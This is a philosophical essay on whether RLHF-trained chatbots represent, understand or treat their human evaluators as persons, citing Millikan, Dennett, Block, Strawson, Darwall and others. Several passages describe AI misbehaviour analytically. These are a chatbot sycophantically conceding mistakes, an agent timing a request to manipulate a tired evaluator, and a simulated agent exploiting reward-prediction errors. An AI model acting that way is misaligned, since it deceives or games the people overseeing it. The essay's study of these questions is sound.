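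It is harder to use the chatbot's training to decide whether the state is about Nora's approval or the score, because her judgement affects the chatbot only through the score. If the reward model wrongly gives high marks for the word "organic", training will favour that word whether she likes it or not. This isn't enough to show that the state is about the score, because in ordinary RLHF the score is not an input to the chatbot. It only determines how training changes the network. Toads' numbers of offspring similarly determine which toads become common, but we don't conclude that toads represent those numbers.

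On Millikan's account, what the state is about depends on why writing steps was rewarded. It was rewarded because Nora liked the steps, and the score recorded this. The state is therefore more plausibly about her approval than about the score, as long as the reward model predicted her correctly. If a program had given the scores from the start, no person's approval would explain why writing steps was rewarded. If hundreds of people had given the feedback, the state would at best be about what they tended to approve of.

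Dennett doubts that there must always be a fact about which candidate is right. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Somebody moves it to Panama, where it also accepts a local coin. We can say that accepting the local coin is a mistake, or that the machine now has a new job, depending on how people use it. Now suppose another company takes over the chatbot, and its evaluator, Omar, happens to share Nora's tastes. The approval state will be active when Omar would approve. On Dennett's view, we needn't look for a hidden fact about whether the state is now about Omar or still about Nora. He says the same of people, since he regards our intentionality as derived from natural selection.

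Perhaps none of the candidates fits exactly. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest on the Brains Blog that networks trained in such unfamiliar ways may represent features that matter for reward but match no human concept. The approval state might be about a mixture of layout, tone and topic that we have no word for but that overlaps with what Nora likes.

### From preferences to uranium

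Whether the approval state is about the evaluator is a special case of a more general problem, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces to Stevan Harnad. In 1990, Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition would lead only to more symbols. Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but they too seem to have no way to connect text to the things it describes.

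Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have internal states that are about things in the world. In their view, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process has given it the function of doing so. Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the text they learn from was written by people who deal with the world. Similarly, most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

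The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next word, and it can succeed or fail at that without any reference to the world. Their main argument therefore appeals to training on human preferences. Suppose judges rank pairs of answers only by how truthful they are. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and preserves internal states that help produce them. Those states helped because they carried information about the world, so carrying that information has become their function. The model can still say false things, because a state can fail to perform its function, as a heart can fail to pump blood.

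More tentatively, they argue that predicting text may sometimes be enough. They cite Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its activations carry information about which pieces are where, and when researchers changed these activations, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Games have strict rules, though, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to work only in limited domains.

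If the argument from preferences succeeds, it shows that a chatbot's states can be about uranium. They need not also be about the judges, whose choices may only connect the states to the world. But the training data records the judges' choices. Suppose the judges wrongly believe that sunflowers in full bloom turn to follow the sun, and therefore prefer answers that say so. On this topic, the training history would favour a state that followed the judges' opinion over one that followed the truth, because the truth would lead to losing answers.

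Coelho Mollo and Millière could treat such errors as noise in a process aimed at accuracy. That works if the judges are usually right and their mistakes are unrelated, but less well if the mistakes are systematic enough for a network to learn. Saying that the developers intended the judges to reward accuracy doesn't help much either, because training adjusts the network to the judges' choices, not to what anyone intended. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the argument as grounding meaning through the goal of pleasing the user, which is different from the goal of accuracy. Readers can therefore agree that preference training gives a state some content but disagree about what that content is.

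In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss worries about the exact content of representations as misguided metaphysics, since they regard theories of representation as scientific explanations. This is reasonable if both descriptions of a toad's state explain its behaviour equally well. But a chatbot would answer differently about sunflowers depending on whether its states track the truth or the judges' opinion, so the choice of description matters to the explanation.

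Grindrod (2024) objects that preference training is a relatively marginal adjustment to an already impressive model, so it would be odd if it gave the model intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model's answers are has nothing to do with whether its states are about anything. Some very simple animals have states that represent their surroundings. This answers the objection as stated, but it leaves open how much of the network could gain new functions from a short period of training.

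Other critics reject the conclusion. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that an expression can have many interpretations, that choosing between them requires a speaker's intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. This mainly challenges the meaning of what a chatbot writes. The approval state isn't an uttered expression, so applying the objection to it would require a further argument that internal states also depend on intentions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant kind of grounding is the connection between a representation and the world, but says the problem is still unsolved.

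Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, asks how a language model differs from a controller that keeps a machine at a set speed. Engineers also adjust the controller's internal states until those states guide the machine successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's state represents speed in a minimal way. But anyone who accepts this should not be very impressed that a chatbot has a state about Nora's approval.

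Suppose that, by chance, an untrained network starts out with exactly the same weights as the trained chatbot. It would give the same answers, and the same pattern would appear whenever Nora would approve. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's historical view, the untrained network's states would be about nothing, because no training had given them functions, though even brief further training could begin to do so. On Dennett's view, the two networks would have the same beliefs, because the same attributions would predict their behaviour equally well. Neither testing the networks' behaviour nor examining their activations could settle this disagreement, so anyone who accepts the historical view also needs the training records.

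### Does it want her approval?

Even if the approval state is about Nora's approval, the chatbot may not believe that she will approve or want her to. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this as a separate question. They argue that language models have internal representations on most of the leading theories that explain representation in physical terms, because the models' states carry information, affect what the models write, support some ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of things such as colours, and result from a kind of selection. They concede that robot vacuum cleaners partly meet some of these conditions, but say that language models meet them much more fully.

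There is also evidence against a simple account of these representations. Some researchers think Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. GPT-4o and similar models failed simple variants of a logic puzzle about what two people know of a third person's birthday.

Representation isn't enough for beliefs and desires, which also have to work together to produce action. If the approval state is a belief, its effect should depend on what the chatbot is trying to do. Researchers could test this by asking the chatbot for an answer that Nora would hate. The state would be working much as a belief does if the chatbot used it to avoid what she likes, and more like a reflex if it only ever pushed answers towards her taste.

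Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of suitable behaviour in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. They find more striking evidence in agents that write software. These agents may list a plan, follow it over many steps and revise it when something fails. We would naturally say that such an agent believes the program has a fault, wants to fix it and intends to run a test first.

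They think the evidence is still inconclusive. A software agent gets its goals from the user's instructions. In the systems they describe, each session starts afresh, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. They also cite Millière's argument that training on preferences produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They consider instability the most serious problem because a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If a model appears to want opposite things depending on how a question is phrased, it hardly seems to want either.

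One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a chatbot playing chess wants to win, while the same chatbot writing a poem in another window has no interest in chess. Another reply is that the chatbot may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. It would then say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

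The second reply would give the chatbot a desire directed at a person, but we can attribute almost any answer to a wish to please. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how the chatbot responds to changes that affect what the user wants and to changes that don't, such as a different font or an extra space. A chatbot that wants to please should respond to the first kind and ignore the second. However, the user it tried to please might not be the evaluator whose judgements trained it.

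Intentions raise the same difficulty as desires. A written plan is good evidence of an intention only if the agent keeps to it when the task is reworded. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore call for more research on how stable a model's strategies are under different prompts. They expect the question to be easier for philosophers who define beliefs by internal representations and their roles, because researchers can inspect every number inside a model and have no such access to a person.

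### Aboutness without consciousness

Neither Dretske's nor Millikan's account of content requires a state to be conscious. A beaver's splash means danger, even though the splash isn't conscious. Dennett doesn't make consciousness a separate requirement either, since he holds that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. On any of these views, the chatbot's approval state could be about Nora even if the chatbot had no experiences.

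Searle disagrees, arguing in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a mental state can have original intentionality only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. Your belief that Paris is in France qualifies even while you are asleep, because you could bring it to mind. On this view, we would have to know whether the chatbot could be conscious of its approval state before saying that the state is about Nora in its own right.

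Some philosophers explain intentionality by the felt character of experience. Goldstein and Levinstein mention such theories but set them aside, because it is hard to tell whether an AI system has the experiences they require. If one of these theories is correct, the experiment with Nora's changing tastes would still show what the chatbot responds to, but not whether any of its states are about her.

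Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish representational content from both consciousness and understanding. They point out that some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges but don't understand edges or know anything about them. Similarly, the chatbot's approval state might represent Nora's approval even if the chatbot had no idea why she gives it.

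## Would an accurate model of an evaluator be understanding?

A school might train a program on old history scripts marked by Mr Hale until it predicts his marks as well as his closest colleague can. Whether the program understands him depends partly on what understanding is. *Machine understanding* (May 2026) sorts the possible answers into model-based accounts, which require the right internal representations, and ability-based accounts, which require the right abilities. Either kind can add a requirement about the system's history or experience.

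| Account or added requirement | What the program would need |
|---|---|
| Model-based | Internal states that stand for what Mr Hale wants and believes, and that the program uses to predict his marks |
| Ability-based | Correct predictions of his marks, including for unfamiliar essays and for changes in what he knows |
| History | A model or an ability that came from contact with him or his marking |
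| Experience | Experiences of its own that are relevantly like his |

The article compares the two families with a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the distance in a table of measurements. The other calculates it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The table gets 83 per cent of a test right and the formula 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks understanding consists in scoring well will prefer the table, while someone who thinks scores are only evidence of what is inside a program will probably prefer the formula, which represents how distance depends on time.

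An ability-based account can also favour the formula if it counts performance on new cases. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, the formula gives about 31 metres, while a table of whole seconds has no entry. New cases matter for reward models too, because engineers train them to match people's verdicts. According to the article, a score becomes poor evidence of understanding once a system has been optimised for it, so a reward model's success on familiar kinds of answer is weak evidence that it understands those people.

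### A table of every essay

Testing a model on new cases can't rule out that it is a lookup table, if the table is large enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. They might choose the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. Whenever somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin the way this one has, picks one, and types its next line. It could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence we see in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

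A machine could predict Mr Hale's marks using a similar table, which lists every possible essay with the mark he would give it. No essay would be new to this machine. The people who compiled the table could also have added a column for the marks he would give after learning the correct date of a treaty. On an ability-based account, the machine seems to understand Mr Hale perfectly, but most of us would say that the compilers understood him and the machine only stores their results.

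Nobody could build such a table. Block arbitrarily assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A defender of the ability view could accept that the table understands Mr Hale, or deny that its behaviour is good enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, takes the second option, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it isn't intelligent. But it is hard to name anything Mr Hale's colleague could tell us about him that the compilers couldn't also store in the table.

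Block's argument is about intelligence, but it applies at least as well to understanding. Tests are still useful, because no real machine can store every possible essay. A machine that predicts Mr Hale's marks on a wide range of unfamiliar essays must use a method more compact than a list. Its performance is therefore good evidence about its internal organisation, even if understanding doesn't consist in performance.

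Adding a requirement about history wouldn't exclude the table either, since Mr Hale might have filled it in himself, and it could hardly be more closely connected to him than that. History seems to matter more for whom a system understands. *Machine understanding* describes an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with Alex B., whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same state. If we say that it understands Alex and not Alex B., the reason must lie in its history. Similarly, the school's program might be a model of Mr Hale and not of an examiner in the next town who marks exactly as he does, because of its history, but that history wouldn't show how well the program understands either of them.

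### A compact model that is wrong

A compact model can also predict well for the wrong reasons. The article mentions a system that learned to predict taxi routes well. When researchers worked out the street map implied by its predictions, they found streets that couldn't exist.

The school's program could make the pupil's mistake, and represent Mr Hale as wanting long essays and believing that counter-arguments make them longer. It would have one variable for what he wants and another for what he believes, and would combine them to make its predictions. As long as the longer essays were also the better argued ones, those predictions could be as good as his colleague's. A model-based account therefore has to require the model to be right about him as well as to have the right form.

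A model of an evaluator needn't be right about everything to count as understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires true representations, because scientists often understand things with the help of deliberate falsehoods, such as frictionless surfaces. A model of Mr Hale that left out his tiredness would mispredict the marks he gives at eleven at night, but it could still be right about why he marks as he does. A rule that combined an essay's length with the time of night might fit his old marks better but miss his reasons completely.

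A more detailed model of an evaluator wouldn't necessarily include his reasons. Block describes another machine, which predicts what a person will do by computing the movements of all the particles in the person's body. He argues that when this machine imitates somebody doing philosophy, it is computing trajectories and not doing philosophy. A machine that predicted Mr Hale this way would have a far more accurate model of him than his colleague has, and would even get the late-night marks right. But its calculation wouldn't identify his dislike of padding as the reason for a low mark.

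The model also has to affect what the system does. *Machine understanding* gives the example of someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation even though his brain encodes information corresponding to it. We would hesitate to say that he understands the law.

### Theory and simulation

Mr Hale's colleague can predict him even though she can't calculate the movements of particles, and philosophers disagree about how she does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), the main dispute is between those who think we apply a theory and those who think we use our own minds as a model.

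On the first view, called the theory-theory, we rely on general principles about minds, though we may be unable to state them. One is that someone who looks at an object in good light will normally see it. Another is that someone who wants a result, and believes an act will bring it about, will normally perform that act.

On the second view, I imagine having your desires and beliefs and let my own decision-making run without acting on the result. I then expect you to do what I decided. The encyclopedia draws an analogy with an aeroplane, whose behaviour we can predict either by calculating it from aerodynamics or by building a model and trying it out.

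The three philosophers who developed the second view disagree about how it works. For example, a colleague might want to know what Mr Hale will think of an essay with no counter-argument.

- For Alvin Goldman, she imagines being in his situation, notices by introspection what state this produces in her, classifies it (as a belief that the essay is unfinished, say) and attributes that state to him. She needs to be able to observe her own mind and to have concepts of mental states.
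- For Robert Gordon, she imagines being Mr Hale, not merely being herself in his chair. She doesn't have to look inward. To find out whether he believes the essay is finished, she asks, from his point of view, whether the essay is finished.
- For Jane Heal, simulation works where one thought gives a reason for another. If Mr Hale thinks every conclusion must answer its best objection, and sees that this one doesn't, his colleague can work out what follows by thinking it through herself. If he has taken a sleeping pill, she can't work out its effect this way, and needs to know something about sleeping pills.

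Heal argues in *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (2000) that the ability to rethink other people's thoughts helps explain what we mean when we say we understand somebody from the inside. This would explain what the particle machine lacked. The colleague who thinks through Mr Hale's argument arrives at the same mark as the machine, but she also sees why it is the right mark if his premises are true.

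Dennett objected that simulating someone is really a way of applying a theory about them. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine happening depends on what I know about physics. In the same way, imagining being another person should depend on what I know about people. Heal and Goldman replied that I need a theory to imagine being a bridge because I am so unlike one, but I am like other people, so I can let my own mind run instead. This requires us to be alike, but we don't have to know that we are.

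### What a system trained on human writing does

This reply makes simulation look less promising for a chatbot, which is unlike Mr Hale in most respects. But in the area Heal describes, it only needs to draw the same conclusions as Mr Hale from the same premises. A chatbot that can work out that an essay leaves an objection unanswered could do the same on Mr Hale's behalf, without any principles about how examiners think.

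Whether this would count as simulation depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other and comes from reusing the mechanism that produces states of the other kind. Reusing a mechanism means using it for something other than its main job. For example, when I picture a banana, I reuse the visual system I normally use to see.

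A language model fits this definition badly. Its first and longest stage of training teaches it to continue texts by people with all sorts of opinions, and only later does it learn to give its own answers as an assistant. A person who simulates someone else reuses their own thinking to model the other person. If a language model reuses anything, it reuses the machinery for continuing other people's writing to produce its own answers. The definition also requires both the simulator and the person simulated to have mental states, and it is disputed whether a chatbot has beliefs. A chatbot therefore probably doesn't simulate Mr Hale in this strict sense, although it may use the same machinery to reach his conclusions as to reach its own.

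Researchers could test whether a model uses the same machinery to predict people's choices as it does to make its own. Simulation theorists expect people to make egocentric errors, attributing their own thoughts and wants to others, because it takes effort to keep one's own views out of the simulation. To look for similar errors in a model, researchers could alter its activations so that it chose more cautiously between bets, then ask it to predict the bets of a person the prompt describes as bold. If it now predicted more cautious bets for her too, the two tasks would probably share machinery. If its predictions about her stayed the same, it would be more likely to have separate knowledge about people. The alteration might also have made the model write about caution everywhere, so the researchers should check that unrelated predictions, such as weather forecasts, hadn't become more pessimistic.

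There is a little evidence for theory. When Prakash and colleagues traced how a Llama model works out what a character believes, they found a step that used information about who can see whom. This resembles the principle that people normally see what is in front of them. But GPT-4o often predicted actions that didn't fit the beliefs and desires it had just inferred. We wouldn't expect this from someone who applied the principle about wants and acts. Neither experiment was designed to distinguish theory from simulation.

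A model could also have learned thousands of narrow associations, such as that history examiners like counter-arguments, without learning general principles about minds or thinking through anyone's reasons. Most likely, a model combines all three methods, in a mixture that varies with the subject. It could think through an examiner's argument, use general facts about tiredness to predict his mistakes, and rely on associations for everything else.

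### The judges who knew what a backflip was

Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, described the backflip experiment in a talk at Yale. The philosopher L. A. Paul then asked a question, which *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* transcribes. She said it was crucial that the people comparing the clips "knew what a backflip was". They could recognise one, so they could say which clip was better.

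Paul was worried about entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic or the arrival of the internet, which people can't describe in advance and which may invalidate their earlier judgements of what is better. She wasn't asking whether a machine understands its judges, but her remark draws attention to something the judges brought to the experiment that the reward model may have lacked.

Someone who knows what a backflip is can recognise one in a gymnast, a cartoon cat or a one-legged robot. Hopper's reward model received only the robot's observations and actions, so it could not be tested on a gymnast. It may have learned what a good backflip is for Hopper, which is part of the judges' standard. Knowing that standard would not be enough to know why the judges wanted a backflip, since people with very different reasons can use the same standard.

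Irina judges children's gymnastics and marks down any backflip that ends with a twisted landing. Three people at the competition know different things about this deduction.

- A father has studied the rule book and can say exactly which landings she will mark down. He has no idea why the rule is there.
- A physiotherapist, who has never tried a backflip, knows that Irina is strict because twisted landings injure knees. She couldn't explain exactly how much of a twist the rule allows.
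- A twelve-year-old gymnast has landed badly and knows the fright that Irina remembers from her own career. She thinks the rule is about neatness.

The father knows Irina's standard, the physiotherapist knows why she applies it, and the gymnast knows something of what it is like to be her. Each lacks the other two kinds of knowledge. The father understands Irina least, but he would best predict her marks at an ordinary competition.

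Someone can also know the reason for a rule without knowing a judge's reason for marking down a landing. Another judge, Paolo, marks down the same landings as Irina, but only because the rule book requires it. Somebody who knew everything about the rule, including why the gymnastics association adopted it, could still confuse his reasons with hers. A reward model fitted to both judges' marks could not distinguish their reasons from those marks, because the marks agree.

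### Does it take experience of one's own?

Some philosophers would say that a machine can't understand Irina because it has never felt anything. *Machine understanding* finds it plausible that truly understanding a grieving person requires putting oneself in her place, and that this takes some experience of what grief is like. It also quotes Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she can't define the word.

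Gordon argues more generally that to think of something as having a mind is to think of it as a subject, another "I", and that this means thinking of it as something whose place one could take in imagination. If he is right, a machine with no point of view of its own could never think of Irina as having a mind, however well it predicted her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a system could use a theory of inner states to predict and explain people's behaviour, and to coordinate with them, without thinking of those states as belonging to an "I". Such a system would lack something that people have when they think about one another, but it might explain their behaviour just as well.

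A second reply is that much of understanding people is understanding their reasons, which we can often do without sharing the experience behind them. The physiotherapist, who has never performed a jump herself, understands why Irina marks down twisted landings. A colour-blind editor can understand why a reader objects to red text on a green background. In Heal's examples too, we move from one thought to the next because of their content, and how it feels to think them makes no difference.

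Experience may also matter only as a way of acquiring understanding. *Machine understanding* suggests that people might have to experience love to form an adequate model of it, but that the model would then be the understanding. A machine could in principle learn the same model from what people have written, unless there is something about love that writing doesn't convey.

These replies don't fully answer the argument. Irina once heard a child's knee give way, and the memory is part of why she is so strict. A machine could know she has this memory, give it the right weight in every prediction, and still not know what it is like to have it. If she said the machine didn't really understand, she would have a point. We can accept this and still say the machine understands why she marks as she does, because otherwise we would have to say the physiotherapist doesn't understand it either.

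### A new mat and a new machine

*Machine understanding* cites the philosopher James Woodward, who connects grasping how things depend on one another with being able to answer "What if things had been different?" We can use this question to tell whether an agent has grasped Irina's reasons or only her standard.

If Irina's gym installs a deep foam pit, where a twisted landing can't hurt anyone's knees, an agent that understands her reasons should expect her to stop objecting to twists there during practice and Paolo to keep objecting. The color of the foam should not change its prediction for either of them. If someone invents a move that lands straight but puts the child's weight on her neck, the agent should predict that Irina will object, even though no rule forbids the move and Irina has never seen it. If new research shows that a slight twist protects the knee, the agent should expect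 Irina to change her mind once she has read the research and believes it.

The agent should also be able to explain these predictions in terms of what Irina cares about, and the explanations should fit together. If it said she ignores twists in the foam pit because she likes foam, it would be right for the wrong reason, and its predictions would probably be wrong once the gym replaced the foam with a trampoline that was hard on the knees.

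Paul's worry returns when something changes more deeply. Suppose that children start wearing motorised braces that make a bad landing impossible and do half the work of the backflip. Irina wants children to be safe and to learn to trust their own bodies, and until now she has never had to choose between the two. One reader of the transcript suggested training a system to ask people questions when it is confused about their preferences, but the reply was that it would first have to know when to be confused. An agent that had learned only Irina's standard would see a straight landing and confidently predict a high mark. If it also grasped her reasons, it would see that they now conflict and that none of her past marks show which matters more to her, so it should predict that she will hesitate.

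## Can a machine respond to an evaluator as a person?

An agent that correctly predicts Irina's hesitation over the motorised braces could ask her whether the children's safety or their trust in their own bodies matters more to her. It could also wait until the end of a long competition, when she is tired and will approve the braces. Both plans use the same prediction, and the manipulative one may even require a better understanding of her, just as confidence tricksters often understand their victims very well.

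Responding to someone as a person depends on what an agent does with its understanding of them, and may require very little understanding. For example, the new girl wrote back to Mr Hale about his comments in the margin even though she was bad at guessing what he thought.

### Reasoning with people and handling them

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) distinguishes responding to someone as a person from taking an objective attitude towards them. If somebody treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show one another. Someone who has these attitudes towards you treats you as a participant in a relationship, while someone who takes an objective attitude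 sees you as a case to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

The Open University explains in its teaching material on Strawson that some interactions are impossible without the reactive attitudes. Strawson's examples are quarrelling and reasoning. You can fight or negotiate with a person you regard wholly objectively, but you can only pretend to reason with them. For example, a nurse may agree with a delirious patient that there are wolves in the corridor without weighing the evidence for it.

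People also sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for instance to avoid the strain of getting involved. A machine that sometimes handles people tactfully isn't sinister, but we can ask whether it can do anything else. A chatbot that admits to a mistake it hasn't made whenever a user asks "Are you sure?" is behaving like the nurse. If it checked its answer, and then either gave way or explained why it still disagreed, it would at least be doing what people do when they reason with each other. However, Strawson was writing about feelings, and nobody knows whether a chatbot has any.

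Stephen Darwall's account, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), depends less on feelings. If a man is standing on your foot, you could point out that he is causing pain and that pain is bad, which gives anyone who can help a reason to do so. You could also demand that he get off, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make claims on him. In another of Darwall's examples, a sergeant orders a private to do push-ups. The private has a reason to do them even if they will do no good, because he is accountable to the sergeant. If he ignores a valid order, he wrongs the sergeant as well as making a mistake.

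Questions can work this way too. In 3:AM's *From the Second Person*, an interviewer asks Darwall what the second-person standpoint is, and Darwall uses the question as his example. The interviewer has the standing to ask, so his asking is itself a reason to answer.

Answering a question doesn't show that a chatbot recognises anyone's standing to ask it. A private who does push-ups only to avoid punishment doesn't recognise the sergeant's authority, and an agent that answers only because answers have earned reward doesn't recognise the questioner's. But we can't infer from reward training alone that an agent lacks this recognition, since armies also use rewards and punishments to teach recruits to respect a sergeant. Darwall adds that a demand makes sense only if the person addressed can freely accept it and hold himself to it, which is why nobody can demand anything of a thermostat. This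 requirement is harder to test.

*Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that Darwall faces a dilemma because he holds both that a demand gives someone a reason he would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligation works this way. A man who steps on a sleeper's foot does seem to have a reason to get off before anyone demands it. If so, an agent might owe it to an evaluator to consider things she never thought to mention.

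### Understanding as something two people do

Some philosophers think we understand other people mainly by interacting with them. Shaun Gallagher argues that we rarely need to infer hidden mental states, because we can see what people intend and feel in their faces, gestures and surroundings. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, in *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), add that an interaction can follow a pattern that neither person controls. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and keep blocking each other although both want to pass. We would miss this pattern if we studied only one person's model of the other.

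An experiment by Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) illustrates the idea. Two people in separate places each moved a cursor along the same invisible line and felt a touch on one finger whenever it met the partner's cursor, a fixed object, or a lure that copied the partner's movements from a short distance away. The touch was the same for all three. Participants clicked when they thought they had met their partner, and about two-thirds of the clicks were right.

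Neither participant could tell the partner from the lure on their own, but together they solved the problem. Each was about as likely to click after touching the lure as after touching the partner, but they met the partner more often. When two people touched, both turned back to investigate, so they kept meeting. Someone who touched the lure also turned back, but the partner had felt nothing and moved on.

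The task was simple, however, and Di Paolo and colleagues later evolved very simple simulated agents that found each other in much the same way as people did. Few people would say that those agents understood each other. Interaction can help people identify a partner, but it doesn't amount to social understanding by itself.

Critics also reply that interaction depends on prediction. The linguist Stephen Levinson points out that people usually begin speaking about a fifth of a second after the other person stops, although preparing a single word takes around three times as long. They must therefore start preparing while the other person is still talking, which requires predicting what is coming. Gallagher could accept this and say that this kind of prediction is a bodily skill, like a tennis player's, and not a theory about the speaker's mind. That is plausible for the timing of a reply but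 less so for its content, because a pupil who tells Mr Hale that he has misread her paragraph has to consider what he took it to mean.

### How children take teaching

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argue that infants are ready from early on to recognise when somebody is teaching them, a capacity they call natural pedagogy. Eye contact, the infant's name and the sing-song speech adults use with babies signal that what follows is meant for the infant, who expects it to be generally useful.

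This expectation can mislead an infant. If an adult hides a toy several times in one place and then hides it somewhere else in full view, ten-month-olds often keep searching the old place. Topál and colleagues (2008) found that infants made this mistake much less often when the adult neither looked at them nor spoke to them. Csibra and Gergely think that when the adult did look at them and speak, the infants took her to be teaching them where the toy belongs. Sceptics think such signals may only hold an infant's attention. Szufnarowska and colleagues (2014) found that infants also followed an adult's gaze after she did something eye-catching that wasn't addressed to them, such as shivering.

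*Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes how older children take account of what a teacher knows. If a teacher who claims to know all about a toy shows a child that its red button turns on a light, the child infers that the toy does nothing else. The child then explores the toy less than if the teacher had been new to it or somebody had interrupted the lesson. Children also rate a teacher lower for leaving out a toy's other functions, even though everything the teacher showed them was true. When children teach, they also consider what the learner knows. If only 3 of a toy's 20 buttons play music, they press all 20 for a learner who knows nothing about the toy, but only the 3 for one who already knows that most of the buttons don't work.

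Michael Tomasello thinks that human cooperation also requires what he calls shared intentionality, in which people have a goal together and know that they do. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) had toddlers and three young chimpanzees play cooperative games with an adult who suddenly stopped. The toddlers often tried to get the adult to start again, while the chimpanzees never did. The chimpanzees had shown little interest in games without a concrete result, so they may have lacked motivation rather than ability. But the toddlers behaved as if the adult had his own part to play in the game.

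Gweon and colleagues want machines to learn from people as children do. They point out that a person who rates a chatbot's answers is in effect its teacher, although RLHF uses her rating as a simple reward signal. In their example, a robot starts vacuuming while a man is trying to nap, and he shouts, "Don't do that again!" A socially intelligent robot would stop, then finish the job when he was awake or out, rather than take his words as a ban on vacuuming. They also suggest that such a machine could learn more from a few answers a rater had picked as the best and worst, and could give more weight to reliable raters.

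This is a research programme, not a tested system. It is also more about how well the machine understands its teachers than about how it treats them. For example, a robot could understand exactly why the man was cross and still treat his nap only as an obstacle to vacuuming.

### When the caregiver leaves

Children keep doing much of what their parents taught them when nobody is there to praise them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) proposes that children do this by learning to reward themselves as their parents did, and it tests the idea with simulated agents.

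An agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward. A simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached the green square, so reaching it in four steps forward earned a net 0.22 points. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the same trip lost the agent 0.18 points. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the green square.

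The researchers then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. The agent's total reward became

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the predicted reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, when the prediction takes over. This agent went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

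The agent could also learn new things after the caregiver left. Some agents had met only one obstacle by then, and afterwards had to cope with five. Those that kept learning from rewards they predicted themselves did better than those that stopped learning. They did not differ significantly from agents that still received the real rewards, but ten runs of each kind may have been too few to detect a small difference.

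The method failed when the second network had too little training data. With a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted reward kept rising while it reached the green square less often. It was moving in loops that exploited errors in the predictions.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a different player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and the agent learned to move it. The agent kept doing this in new grids after the caregiver had left, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare to the warm glow people feel when they help someone. But the agent could have learned the same behaviour if a ball had been rolling towards the green square instead of a player walking there, so the task did not require it to treat the other player as someone with a goal.

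Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that real caregivers would probably praise the agent for moving the boulder, because that completes its part. An agent of this kind would conclude that moving boulders was the goal. It would also need a way to distinguish approval of a means from approval of an end.

The experiment gives a good account of how a learner can stop depending on reward. Knox and Stone's TAMER agents could also continue without their trainers. This agent can plan ahead too, but it is no more responsive to the caregiver. If she decided while she was away that she preferred blue squares, and came back to say so, the agent could learn this only through a series of smaller rewards.

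### Approval as a reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that people's desire for approval works differently. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he proposes that the human brain has an innate "Approval Reward". It is strongest when you and another person, say Zoe, are paying attention to each other. You feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The reward is fainter when Zoe is absent and you imagine what she would think. Byrnes believes that this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

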